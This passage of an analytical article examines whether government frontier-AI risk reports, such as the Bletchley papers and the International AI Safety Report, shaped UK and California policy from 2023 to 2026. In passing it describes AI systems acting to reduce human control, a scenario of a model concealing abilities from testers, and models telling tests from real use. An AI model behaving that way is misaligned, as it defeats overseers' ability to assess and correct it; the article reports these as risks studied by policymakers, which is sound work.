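# Have government reports on frontier AI risk shaped policy? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

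## What the reports are and how influence on a decision can be recognised

Since October 2023, governments and international bodies have published a series of assessments of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The assessments cover what these systems can do, what harm they might cause or help people to cause, and how well the known safeguards work. The UK government issued the first in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An international group of experts, a British testing institute and a United Nations panel have since added their own. The assessments are meant to inform decisions, but it is hard to establish whether ministers, legislators and regulators decided anything differently because of them.

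Most of the documents concern *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, applies the term to highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best models of the day. In 2023 those were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AlphaFold falls outside the definition because it does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the phrase "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Under either definition, the models that count as frontier AI change over time, so findings about them go out of date quickly. Early in 2026 the same writers judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about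 half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

A *scanning product* is a report or published test result, made or commissioned by governments, that describes emerging AI capabilities and risks to inform decisions. The name comes from horizon scanning, the practice of looking for developments before they force a response. The definition excludes a company's safety document about its own model. It includes the International AI Safety Report, even though independent experts write it and have full discretion over its content. Leaders at Bletchley asked for the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of the panel that reviews its drafts. Its secretariat includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The UK founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February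 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*.

### The main products

The first report in the series is the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), which an outside panel reviewed before the summit. It came with companion papers, including the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report followed at the Seoul summit, as Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025) recounts. The full version was published as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

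Two shorter Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report came out before its second edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explained that no single annual report could keep up with the field. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered capabilities and risks, and the second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), said governments would discuss the findings at India's AI Impact Summit later that month.

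Some governments circulate the series themselves. The Australian government's web pages *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) introduce the documents to Australian readers and name the country's panel member and contributors. Pages like these are evidence that a document reached a government, but not that anyone there acted on it.

The last two reports on the list come from outside the series. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces AISI's first public overview, which pools results from two years of model tests. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.

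| Date | Product | Kind | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Bletchley papers | Broad risk report with companion papers | UK government |
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim version | Broad risk report | Modern Diplomacy, for the Seoul summit |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Broad risk report | Australian government |
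| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Short update on capabilities and risks | Bengio and colleagues |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Short update on safeguards and risk management | Australian government |
| 18 December 2025 | AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report | Overview of many model tests | UK government |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | Broad risk report | PR Newswire |
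| 2026, several dates | AISI's published tests | Tests of particular models | AISI |
| 1 July 2026 | UN scientific panel's preliminary report | Broad report on opportunities, risks and impacts | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

For the most part, the broad reports on this list contain no recommendations for a government to accept or reject, so any link between their findings and a government's decisions has to be inferred. The UK government marked its Bletchley papers as not being government policy, and the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its stated aim is to help policymakers through an *evidence dilemma*: rules made early may turn out useless and hard to remove, while waiting for solid evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel describes much the same dilemma.

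### Broad reports and tests of single models

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a particular AI model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Testers set the model a task under fixed conditions and record how far it gets. A more demanding design, the uplift study, compares people who use the model with people who have, say, only the internet, to measure how much difference the model makes.

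A broad risk report reviews existing research on a whole class of systems, assesses its strength, and records where experts disagree. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and outside specialists, a government-nominated panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts. Such a report carries authority, but it takes a long time to produce and rarely bears on one pending decision. A test result, by contrast, concerns a particular model and task, and somebody may have to decide that same week whether to release the model.

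Company practice shows that a test can lead directly to a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Those tests and decisions were private, so they are not evidence about government scanning. Still, direct influence should be easier to find for tests than for broad reports, because a test addresses a question that somebody already has to answer.

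A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. The UK government warned in 2023 that users and researchers often discover abilities that testing before release had missed. Better prompts or added tools can reveal them. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. An official who is reassured by a low score may therefore be underestimating what the model can do.

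### Four kinds of use

Much of the vocabulary for describing how research influences decisions dates from the late 1970s, when American researchers wanted to know why so much government-funded social science seemed to have no effect. Alkin and King (2016) trace the labels in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*. Robert Rich separated "instrumental" from "conceptual" use in 1977, and Karin Knorr added "symbolic" use the same year. Carol Weiss gave the fullest account of conceptual use, which she called enlightenment, and people still cite her 1979 article for the whole typology. AcaWiki's summary of that article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven meanings of "use". Three of the ideas in this literature are the most useful for judging reports on AI, along with the possibility that a report has no effect.

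*Direct use*, or instrumental use, means that somebody takes or changes a decision because of a specific finding. Weiss thought it rare. It needs a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them while they are still considering the issue and that do not conflict with strong political interests. "Most studies appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark," she wrote. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the US census as an exception, because the law uses a formula to turn its counts into seats in Congress. It also cites an estimate that programmes chosen for proven effectiveness took less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. That is a narrow measure, but it is a reason not to expect reports to produce laws.

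*Conceptual use* means that a report changes how officials describe or understand a problem without dictating a decision. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway quotes this line in arguing that conceptual use is probably by far the more common kind.

In *justifying use* (the symbolic kind), officials cite a report to support a decision they have already made. Knorr also had in mind a second tactic, in which an official announces a study to look busy while delaying action. Scientists tend to complain about such uses. The National Research Council is more forgiving. It argues that once one side uses evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged.

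*Non-use* means that a finding reaches decision-makers but no matching decision follows. The term does not cover reports that no official saw. Alkin and King give an early example from nineteenth-century Boston, where the authorities tested schoolchildren in a range of subjects but stopped after two years because nobody used the results. Non-use can be reasonable, since a finding about risk does not establish what a remedy would cost or who would oppose it.

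An invented example shows how one report can lead to direct, conceptual and justifying use, and also to non-use. Suppose a government's science office publishes a report in March on voice cloning by frontier models. Its testers found that a clone made from ten seconds of speech got past banks' telephone identity checks nine times in ten. Direct use occurs when the banking regulator, which had planned to allow such checks for five more years, sees the figure and bans them from the autumn. Conceptual use occurs at the interior ministry, where officials had always filed voice fraud under consumer complaints. After reading the report, they start to describe voice fraud as a threat to proof of identity, and the next security strategy adopts their language, though no particular measure results. The finance minister makes justifying use of the report when she quotes it in May at the opening of an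 anti-fraud centre she had decided in January to fund. The health minister was briefed on the testers' warning that emergency call handlers could not tell clones from real callers but changed nothing, which is non-use.

Asking whether the report "was used" would get four different answers here. The sensible unit is one finding and one decision.

Real cases are harder to classify, as the people who devised the categories knew. Alkin and King quote Pelz, who tried to distinguish the categories in 1978. If evidence persuades an official to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If he has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens his belief in it, the use is conceptual. If it helps him defend B before a committee, the use is symbolic. An official could easily use the same page of a report in both of the last two ways. Symbolic use can also affect legislation, because a minister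 who cites a report purely to justify her bill may win over members who would have voted against it.

### Four questions for a documented case

Nobody can observe an official's thinking, so evidence of influence has to come from dates, documents and comparison with other explanations. Four questions cover most of this evidence.

1. Did the product exist, at least in draft, before officials settled the decision?
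2. Is there a documentary trace, meaning a citation, quotation or borrowed definition that links the decision document to the product?
3. Does the decision match something specific to the product?
4. What else could have caused it?

The timing question rules out the most cases. In the invented example, it rules out the anti-fraud centre because the minister committed the money two months before the report came out. Drafts count because officials often see them. Government nominees review the International AI Safety Report before publication, for example, so it could have influenced a decision made shortly before its release. It is harder to establish when officials made a decision, which is often before they announced it.

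A documentary trace shows contact between the report and the people who wrote the decision. A definition that drafters copied into the operative part of a law is a stronger trace than a footnote in a preamble, because the definition determines who has to obey the law and the footnote imposes no obligations.

By 2024 anyone who followed AI policy had heard that frontier models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a law that mentions those dangers could have drawn on dozens of sources. A distinctive phrase, an unusual category or a test result that appeared nowhere else is better evidence that a report influenced the law, because a match is less likely to be a coincidence. This standard is harder for broad reports to meet than for tests, which is somewhat unfair. Broad reports synthesise other people's findings, so a government that acts on one of those findings could have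 met it elsewhere. A test of an unreleased model may be the only source of its results.

The last question is what officials would have decided if the product had not existed, which is called the *counterfactual*. Company lobbying, a scandal, an election, another country's law or a rival report may explain a decision just as well. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on how foundations should judge their advocacy grants describes "foggy chains of causality in politics" and concludes that evaluating a particular project is almost impossible. That seems too pessimistic for cases with good records, where one can compare an early draft with the final text or look at a similar government that lacked the report, but a firm answer will still be unusual.

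If the first three answers are yes and there is no apparent strong rival cause, direct use is the best interpretation. If the new language appears in official documents but no decision depends on it, the use is conceptual. Citing a report to support a decision already made is justification, even if the minister says the science guided the decision.

### Why citations mislead in both directions

Counting citations is not enough to establish influence, because officials have reasons to cite research whether or not it affected their decisions. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, attributed this to convention. Good decision-makers are expected to study the facts, so officials benefit when colleagues and the public see them commission studies, call in experts and quote the results. A citation that would have appeared anyway is weak evidence of influence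 and mainly shows that someone in the organisation knew of the report.

If officials don't cite a report, that is also weak evidence that it had no influence. Weiss observed that many decisions are never made as formal choices. People in different offices take small steps, each step closes off some options, and people recognise only afterwards that a policy exists. In her word, the decision "accretes". The people involved act on what they already believe, some of which came from research they never read. She listed staff briefings, expert commissions, newspapers, interest groups, and loose networks of specialists who follow an issue for years as the channels through which findings travel. Busy politicians get most of their information this way, and by the time an idea reaches them, it is usually no longer linked to the original report. The National Research Council notes that officials can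 seldom say exactly how they used a piece of knowledge, so asking them later is of limited help.

The UK government says that AISI's findings feed into its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. Much of that work leaves no public record, and some of it could not be made public. Counting citations therefore favours long public documents that drafters like to quote, and tends to miss test results that officials pass on in private meetings.

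An evaluation that used interviews and internal drafts could overcome some of these problems, but nobody appears to have published one for the International AI Safety Report, the most ambitious of these reports. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to a public consultation, credits the government's Bletchley papers with having "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. That may well be right, but the government was assessing its own work and did not explain what would have happened without the papers.

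## Use as justification: the Bletchley summit papers

The UK government published the Bletchley papers on 25 October 2023. The next day Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, presented them in a speech at the Royal Society and announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute. Their publication can hardly have caused a decision announced one day later, but ministers may have known the analysis for months by then, so the analysis could still have influenced them.

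### What the papers claimed

The UK government published three papers, according to the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In the main one, the discussion paper *Frontier AI*, the government expected fast progress to continue for several years because developers were adding computing power, data and better algorithms all at once, and a limit on one would probably not stop the others. The paper groups the dangers under three headings. "Societal harms" include biased decisions, lost jobs and a flood of convincing false content. "Misuse" means help for people planning cyberattacks, disinformation, or biological and chemical weapons. "Loss of control" means that people hand important decisions to AI systems and cannot take them back, or that the systems themselves act to reduce human control. Many experts thought loss of control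 very unlikely, but others considered it a real possibility, and perhaps a permanent catastrophe.

Eight outside experts reviewed the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI. They only commented on it, and the government stated that it represented neither their views nor government policy. The paper's introduction states its conclusion before giving reasons: "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed ..." This order may suggest that the paper was meant to justify a view the government already held, but two sentences are weak evidence, and introductions often open with the conclusion.

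The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, wrote the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It consulted more than 50 experts, whose estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office noted that many of those who predicted an early arrival had a commercial interest in AGI. It judged that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to humanity's existence from future systems that were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", but noted that many experts considered this highly unlikely.

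The same paper sketches five scenarios for 2030:

- "Unpredictable advanced AI": open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents, and terrorist groups try to build biological weapons with them.
- "AI disrupts the workforce": fairly narrow systems automate enough work in some sectors to set off a public backlash.
- "AI 'Wild West'": many moderately capable systems are on the market, and the authorities struggle with the volume of fraud and other crime.
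- "Advanced AI on a knife edge": a large company launches what it calls an AGI, and testers cannot tell whether it is concealing abilities from them.
- "AI disappoints": progress slows, investors move on and most people feel indifferent.

The office built these scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a later update, the team removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the final five. The office left out new government action and any benign future because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions.

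The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looked only as far as 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments. It used a fixed probability scale, on which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent and "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent. It judged that generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content, would more probably amplify existing risks than create new ones. The technology would almost certainly let less skilled attackers do things previously beyond them. It was unlikely to automate computer hacking fully by 2025, and terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would still have to obtain materials. The paper also judged that regulation around the world was "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments".

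### The case for justification

The government had made several of the decisions public at least four months before these papers came out. In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, it dismissed the idea of a wide-ranging law like the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Freshfields recounts in *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) cited £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI safety. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models, and that the UK would host a global summit later that year.

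The institute was largely a new status for an existing team rather than a new decision. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, issued on 2 November, describes the institute as putting the Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing" after four months of building the team. Ian Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's external advisers stayed too. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter that technology secretary Michelle Donelan sent to a House of Lords committee the same day, describes a move into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023). Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took on the taskforce's safety research and testing but not its search for uses of AI in the public sector, which stayed in Donelan's department.

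Sunak also said openly that his position on regulation did not rest on the papers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he called this "a point of principle" that followed from a belief in innovation. He then added a second argument by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The papers helped with that second argument because they dwell on how little anyone knew, but the white paper had already taken the same position in March.

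Sunak also drew on the papers selectively. He called them "a stark warning" and listed the dangers they described, from chemical weapons to the loss of human control. But he left out an awkward passage in which the Government Office for Science reported that most experts it spoke to thought policy intervention was necessary to deal with the risks comprehensively. The possible measures it listed included compulsory reporting of large training runs and compulsory safety assessments. It did not recommend these, and the main paper asked only for research, so Sunak did not contradict his advisers. Still, he used the papers' uncertainty and omitted the possible rules, so he was probably looking for support for a view he already held.

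### The reply: ministers did not need to wait for publication

The analysis is older than its publication date, which is the date used so far. The Government Office for Science did its research between April and September 2023. In its acknowledgements, it thanks officials from the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office, the technology department and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, among many others, for advice, workshops or comments on drafts. Several of these bodies would have had to pay for a permanent institute, coordinate its work or share secrets with it. The intelligence assessments behind the third paper must also have predated it. Ministers could have heard the findings in briefings long before October. On this reading, the papers resemble the policy because the policy followed from the analysis, which was published only afterwards.

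The reply works best for the decisions announced in October. In June Sunak had promised neither a permanent institute nor an international expert panel, and had spoken of making the UK the "geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". By 26 October the emphasis had moved from regulation to testing and research. The analysis could plausibly have changed his mind in between. A state testing institute fits the discussion paper well, since the UK government observed there that AI models needed checking by people outside the companies and that governments had little capacity to do it.

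The June announcements fit less well. The Government Office for Science had been at work for about two months at most, and Sunak attributed the worry to warnings from "the very pioneers of AI". In October he quoted a public statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those public warnings are a strong rival explanation for the summit and the money. For the scenarios, cause and effect even seem to run the other way. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says the office developed them "swiftly" to feed into the summit, so at least part of the analysis existed because of a decision to hold one.

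Taking the decisions separately gives a more useful answer than a single verdict on the papers.

| Decision | First dated statement | State of the analysis | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wide-ranging AI law | March 2023 | Science office's work had not begun | Justifying use |
| £100 million taskforce, access to models, a summit | By 12 June 2023 | About two months in | Probably justifying use |
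| The summit's five objectives | 4 September 2023 | Nearly finished | Open |
| A permanent institute | 26 October 2023 | Finished | Open, with the existing taskforce as a strong rival cause |
| An international expert panel | 26 October 2023 | Finished | Open; Sunak named the UN's climate panel as his inspiration |

Internal records could settle the open cases. The most useful would be the advice that officials gave Sunak on the taskforce's future, with its date and attachments. If officials offered him a choice between closing the team and making it permanent, and relied on the science office's draft to recommend making it permanent, the institute would be a case of direct use. If Downing Street chose an institute in July and afterwards asked for papers to publish alongside it, the use would be justification. The Treasury's funding approval and the circulation lists for the drafts would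 narrow the dates. The instruction to write the discussion paper might reveal more, since it would show what ministers wanted the paper for.

### The wording of the Declaration and the roundtables

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Participants also met in roundtables that day, and the UK published a summary of each. The categories in the declaration and the summaries closely resemble those in the discussion paper, as do the institute's first testing priorities.

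| Discussion paper | Bletchley Declaration | Roundtable summaries | Institute's testing priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: dual-use science, cyber, disinformation | Intentional misuse; concern about biotechnology, cybersecurity, disinformation | Misuse, especially biosecurity and cybersecurity | Dual-use capabilities |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Loss of control | Loss of control |
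| Societal harms | Fairness, bias, privacy and other issues, mostly in a passage on AI in general | Integration of frontier AI into society | Societal impacts |
| Unexpected capabilities, outside the three headings | Capabilities that are "hard to predict" | Unpredictable advances | No separate priority |
| Weak safeguards, as a factor behind many risks | Safety testing by developers | Raised in several sessions | System safety and security |

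The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also defines frontier AI in nearly the same way as the papers. Both use "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed", among other phrases. A borrowed definition would normally count as strong documentary evidence of influence.

The match between the definitions in the papers and the Declaration is good evidence that the UK shaped the Declaration's text, but poor evidence that other governments read the papers and found them convincing. British officials had settled the definition and then used it in both the papers and the summit they were hosting. The Government Office for Science called it "the government's chosen definition", and the discussion paper introduces it as the definition for the purposes of the summit. The Declaration does not mention the papers, and it extends its concern to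 narrow AI systems with dangerous abilities, which the discussion paper had put outside its scope.

One sentence in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is harder to explain by shared vocabulary. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control repeats the science office's judgement on existential threat almost word for word, including the phrase "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Somebody must have copied it, most likely a British official who had the paper to hand. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session, but the UK published the summaries after discussing the points with each chair. The summary omits the office's accompanying sentence about the many experts who thought the danger highly unlikely, and instead includes a remark that researchers were actively discussing the question.

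The discussion at Bletchley also went further than the papers had. The same summary raises the possibility of restricting frontier AI development, or even pausing some aspects of it. According to the summary of another session, which Donelan chaired, company safety policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". This is in some tension with the Prime Minister's speech a week earlier.

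Not everyone accepted the order of priorities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the dispute in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Many civil society groups argued that the narrow focus on frontier models served powerful companies and drew attention away from bias and discrimination. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a related point in London on the first day of the summit, asking whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. The summary of the roundtable on society also calls present-day harms "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The science office had kept the term for threats to humanity as a whole. The participants used the British categories even as they disputed which mattered most, which counts as modest conceptual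 use. The agenda probably influenced them more than the papers did. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding and Sunak's speech as having framed the discussion.

### Citations after the summit

The institute's founding document uses the papers more simply, as evidence of risk. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that advanced AI posed significant risks "as detailed in the government's paper", and then explained why the country needed an institute to study them. The institute would test models, do research and share what it learned. It would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. This design suited a government that wanted to act on AI risk without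 legislating, and the discussion paper's call for research supported both acting and not legislating.

The discussion paper more plausibly influenced the testing priorities, because a new organisation has to decide what to test first and the paper contained a ready list. The direction of influence is still uncertain, because the technology department was responsible for both the paper and the founding document, and the taskforce had already spent four months preparing tests. The taskforce's work may have shaped the paper rather than the reverse.

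In its response to the white paper consultation, published on 6 February 2024, the UK government credited the papers with laying groundwork for an international agreement. It also cited the discussion paper twice, once on the difficulty of defining AI and once for the forecast that rapid progress would continue. Donelan's foreword refers to "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks" that the government's "thought leadership exercises have revealed". These are the discussion paper's three headings, with "loss of control" changed to "autonomy risks".

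The response's most consequential borrowing is its definition of "highly capable general-purpose AI", which reuses the summit's wording for frontier AI. The government used this category to pick out the few developers that might one day face binding requirements. It now expected every country to need legislation eventually, and it promised to act "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". The white paper had relied on existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields. The separate case for rules on the largest developers therefore changed how the government described the problem, although no rule followed at the time.

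How much the government's approach changed is open to dispute. Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found "very little movement" from the original approach and a good deal of self-congratulation. He was writing mainly about how public bodies buy and use AI, a subject on which the frontier papers had little to offer. The ideas could also have come from other sources. The consultation drew 409 written responses, and the government stated that it had also built in the results of the summit. Conceptual use is plausible here, but nobody could use the published record to separate the papers' contribution from that of the other sources.

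### What became of the 2030 scenarios

In October 2023, the Government Office for Science promised to publish a fuller version of its scenarios "shortly". The fuller version appeared on the papers' web page on 28 April 2025, under a different government (UK government, 2023). The delay did not necessarily keep officials from using it, since the short versions were already public and the office could circulate the rest internally.

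The Government Office for Science says its scenarios were in regular demand. In the foreword to the 2026 update, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that departments had used the first set "to stress test policies and explore the impacts of AI". The office updated the scenarios in June 2026 with AISI and the technology department, adding the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and replacing all five stories. AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. The office cites an estimate that the length of software tasks a leading model could complete in about half of attempts had grown from 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

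A stress test of this kind could lead to direct use if a department found that its plan would fail in one of the five futures and rewrote it, but McLean's foreword gives no example of this. Demand for the scenarios shows that officials found them worth having, which is more than many government reports achieve. Even one plan showing what a department changed because of the scenarios would be better evidence of influence.

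## Use as a source of terms and categories: the International AI Safety Report in California

In July 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53, a bill about the largest AI developers, State Assembly staff quoted the International AI Safety Report at length. The Assembly had no part in producing the report, so distinctive wording from it in the bill's papers probably came from the report itself or from someone who had read it. This makes California a clearer test of influence than Bletchley, where shared wording proved little because the same government wrote the papers and took most of the decisions.

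### Who writes the report

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a project that leaders requested at Bletchley, and has final responsibility for the text. For the January 2025 edition, Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead and Daniel Privitera the lead writer, with a writing group from universities, think tanks and research organisations. Including advisers and panel members, 96 experts contributed. The British government gave operational support and owns the copyright. In his foreword, Bengio thanked it for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

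Some governments nominated officials to the advisory panel, and others nominated academics. The United States, for example, named Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and Australia named Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role in the 2026 edition as giving technical feedback only, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The United States does not appear in that edition's list of nominating governments.

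The International AI Safety Report does not make policy recommendations, which limits how a legislature can use it. It describes which safeguards exist and how well they work, but leaves governments to decide how cautious to be. This probably makes it easier for governments with opposing views on regulation to support the same project. It also leaves legislators with no recommendations to put into a bill, so they can only borrow the report's definitions, risk categories or account of the problem.

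The report's evidence also goes out of date. The first full edition covers material published before 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced much stronger test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note asking readers to keep them in mind. By the time of the Assembly hearing in July 2025, the evidence was more than seven months old.

### The evidence dilemma and the three categories

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting too long. It arises because AI capabilities can improve in leaps, and the risks that depend on them can appear just as suddenly. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A government that waits for solid data on such a risk may get the data only after the harm has spread.

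The International AI Safety Report does not say which mistake is worse, but it describes two partial solutions. Some risk management frameworks set safeguards in advance that take effect when new evidence of a danger appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. With either approach, governments need not settle the whole question now, but someone still has to decide what counts as enough evidence.

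The January 2025 edition sorts risks into three categories:

- **Malicious use** covers people who set out to do harm with AI, through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** cause harm that nobody intended. They include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** come from the wide use of AI across society. Examples are lost jobs, dependence on a few suppliers, environmental damage, and breaches of privacy or copyright.

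The strength of the evidence varies within each category. The International AI Safety Report treats scams, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms. It describes the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as still emerging, with experts interpreting it differently.

The report's categories resemble the Bletchley headings of misuse, loss of control and societal harms, so a later document that sorts risks in a similar way may not have drawn on the report. The phrase "evidence dilemma" is more distinctive. The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma and the names of all three categories, but it has a narrower scope and no longer covers bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as separate topics.

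### The veto that came first

The California case begins with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess its dangers before release and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

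Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he would not accept a law that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, however people used them, and ignored smaller ones that might be as dangerous. In reply, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

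Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to provide the kind of analysis he had found missing. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and rewrote it after the final report.

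### What the Assembly committee borrowed

Before a California legislative committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis explaining the bill, its background and the arguments on each side. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, introduces in its second paragraph critics who think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation. Staff answered them by quoting the evidence dilemma in full and presenting Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI".

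This stretches the quotation somewhat, because half of the dilemma is the critics' own point that early measures may prove useless. Staff quoted both halves but used the passage to show that waiting has drawbacks too.

A few lines later, staff wrote that Newsom's veto had "emphasized the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma". Newsom issued the veto four months before the January 2025 edition. His advisers may have known of the project, because an interim version of the report had been public since May 2024, but the long passages of the veto message that the committee quotes don't mention it. The term fits part of his reasoning, since he worried both about waiting for a disaster and about legislating without evidence. It fits his complaint about large models less well, because that was a disagreement over whom to regulate.

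Applying a report's term to an older political dispute is a clear example of conceptual use. The January 2025 edition cannot have influenced the veto, but committee staff used its term to describe what they thought the veto had been about. Members who read the analysis would have seen SB 53 as an attempt to solve a recognised problem rather than as a second try at a bill the governor had rejected.

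In their background section, staff again drew on the report, taking from it a definition of AI agents and a forecast that by 2030 developers might train models with 10,000 times the computing power used in 2023. They also used its definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires at least human-level results on nearly every cognitive task. The International AI Safety Report had warned that the term has no universal definition, and the committee likewise called such milestones vaguely defined. Staff quoted the dilemma a second time at the end of their survey of risks. At least eight footnotes in the analysis cite the report.

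Staff seem to have taken the three risk categories from a summary in the California working group's report, although their footnote cites the International AI Safety Report. Their sentences closely follow that summary. Both Californian texts describe loss of control as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer", whereas the International AI Safety Report says that systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control". Both Californian texts also list the same systemic risks in the same order. Staff had probably opened the international report as well, because they cite page numbers and quote a definition of agents that the working group did not use.

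The quotation could also count as justifying use, because the bill already existed and staff used the passage to answer its opponents. It is hard to identify a vote that the quotation might have changed, since the Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0 and the Assembly committee approved the bill by 10–0.

### The route through the California Report

The working group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), is itself a scanning product, because the governor commissioned it to inform state policy on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report in describing the state of the technology. They quote the International Report's evidence dilemma and its definition of artificial general intelligence, and summarise its account of what models could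 and could not do and where experts disagreed.

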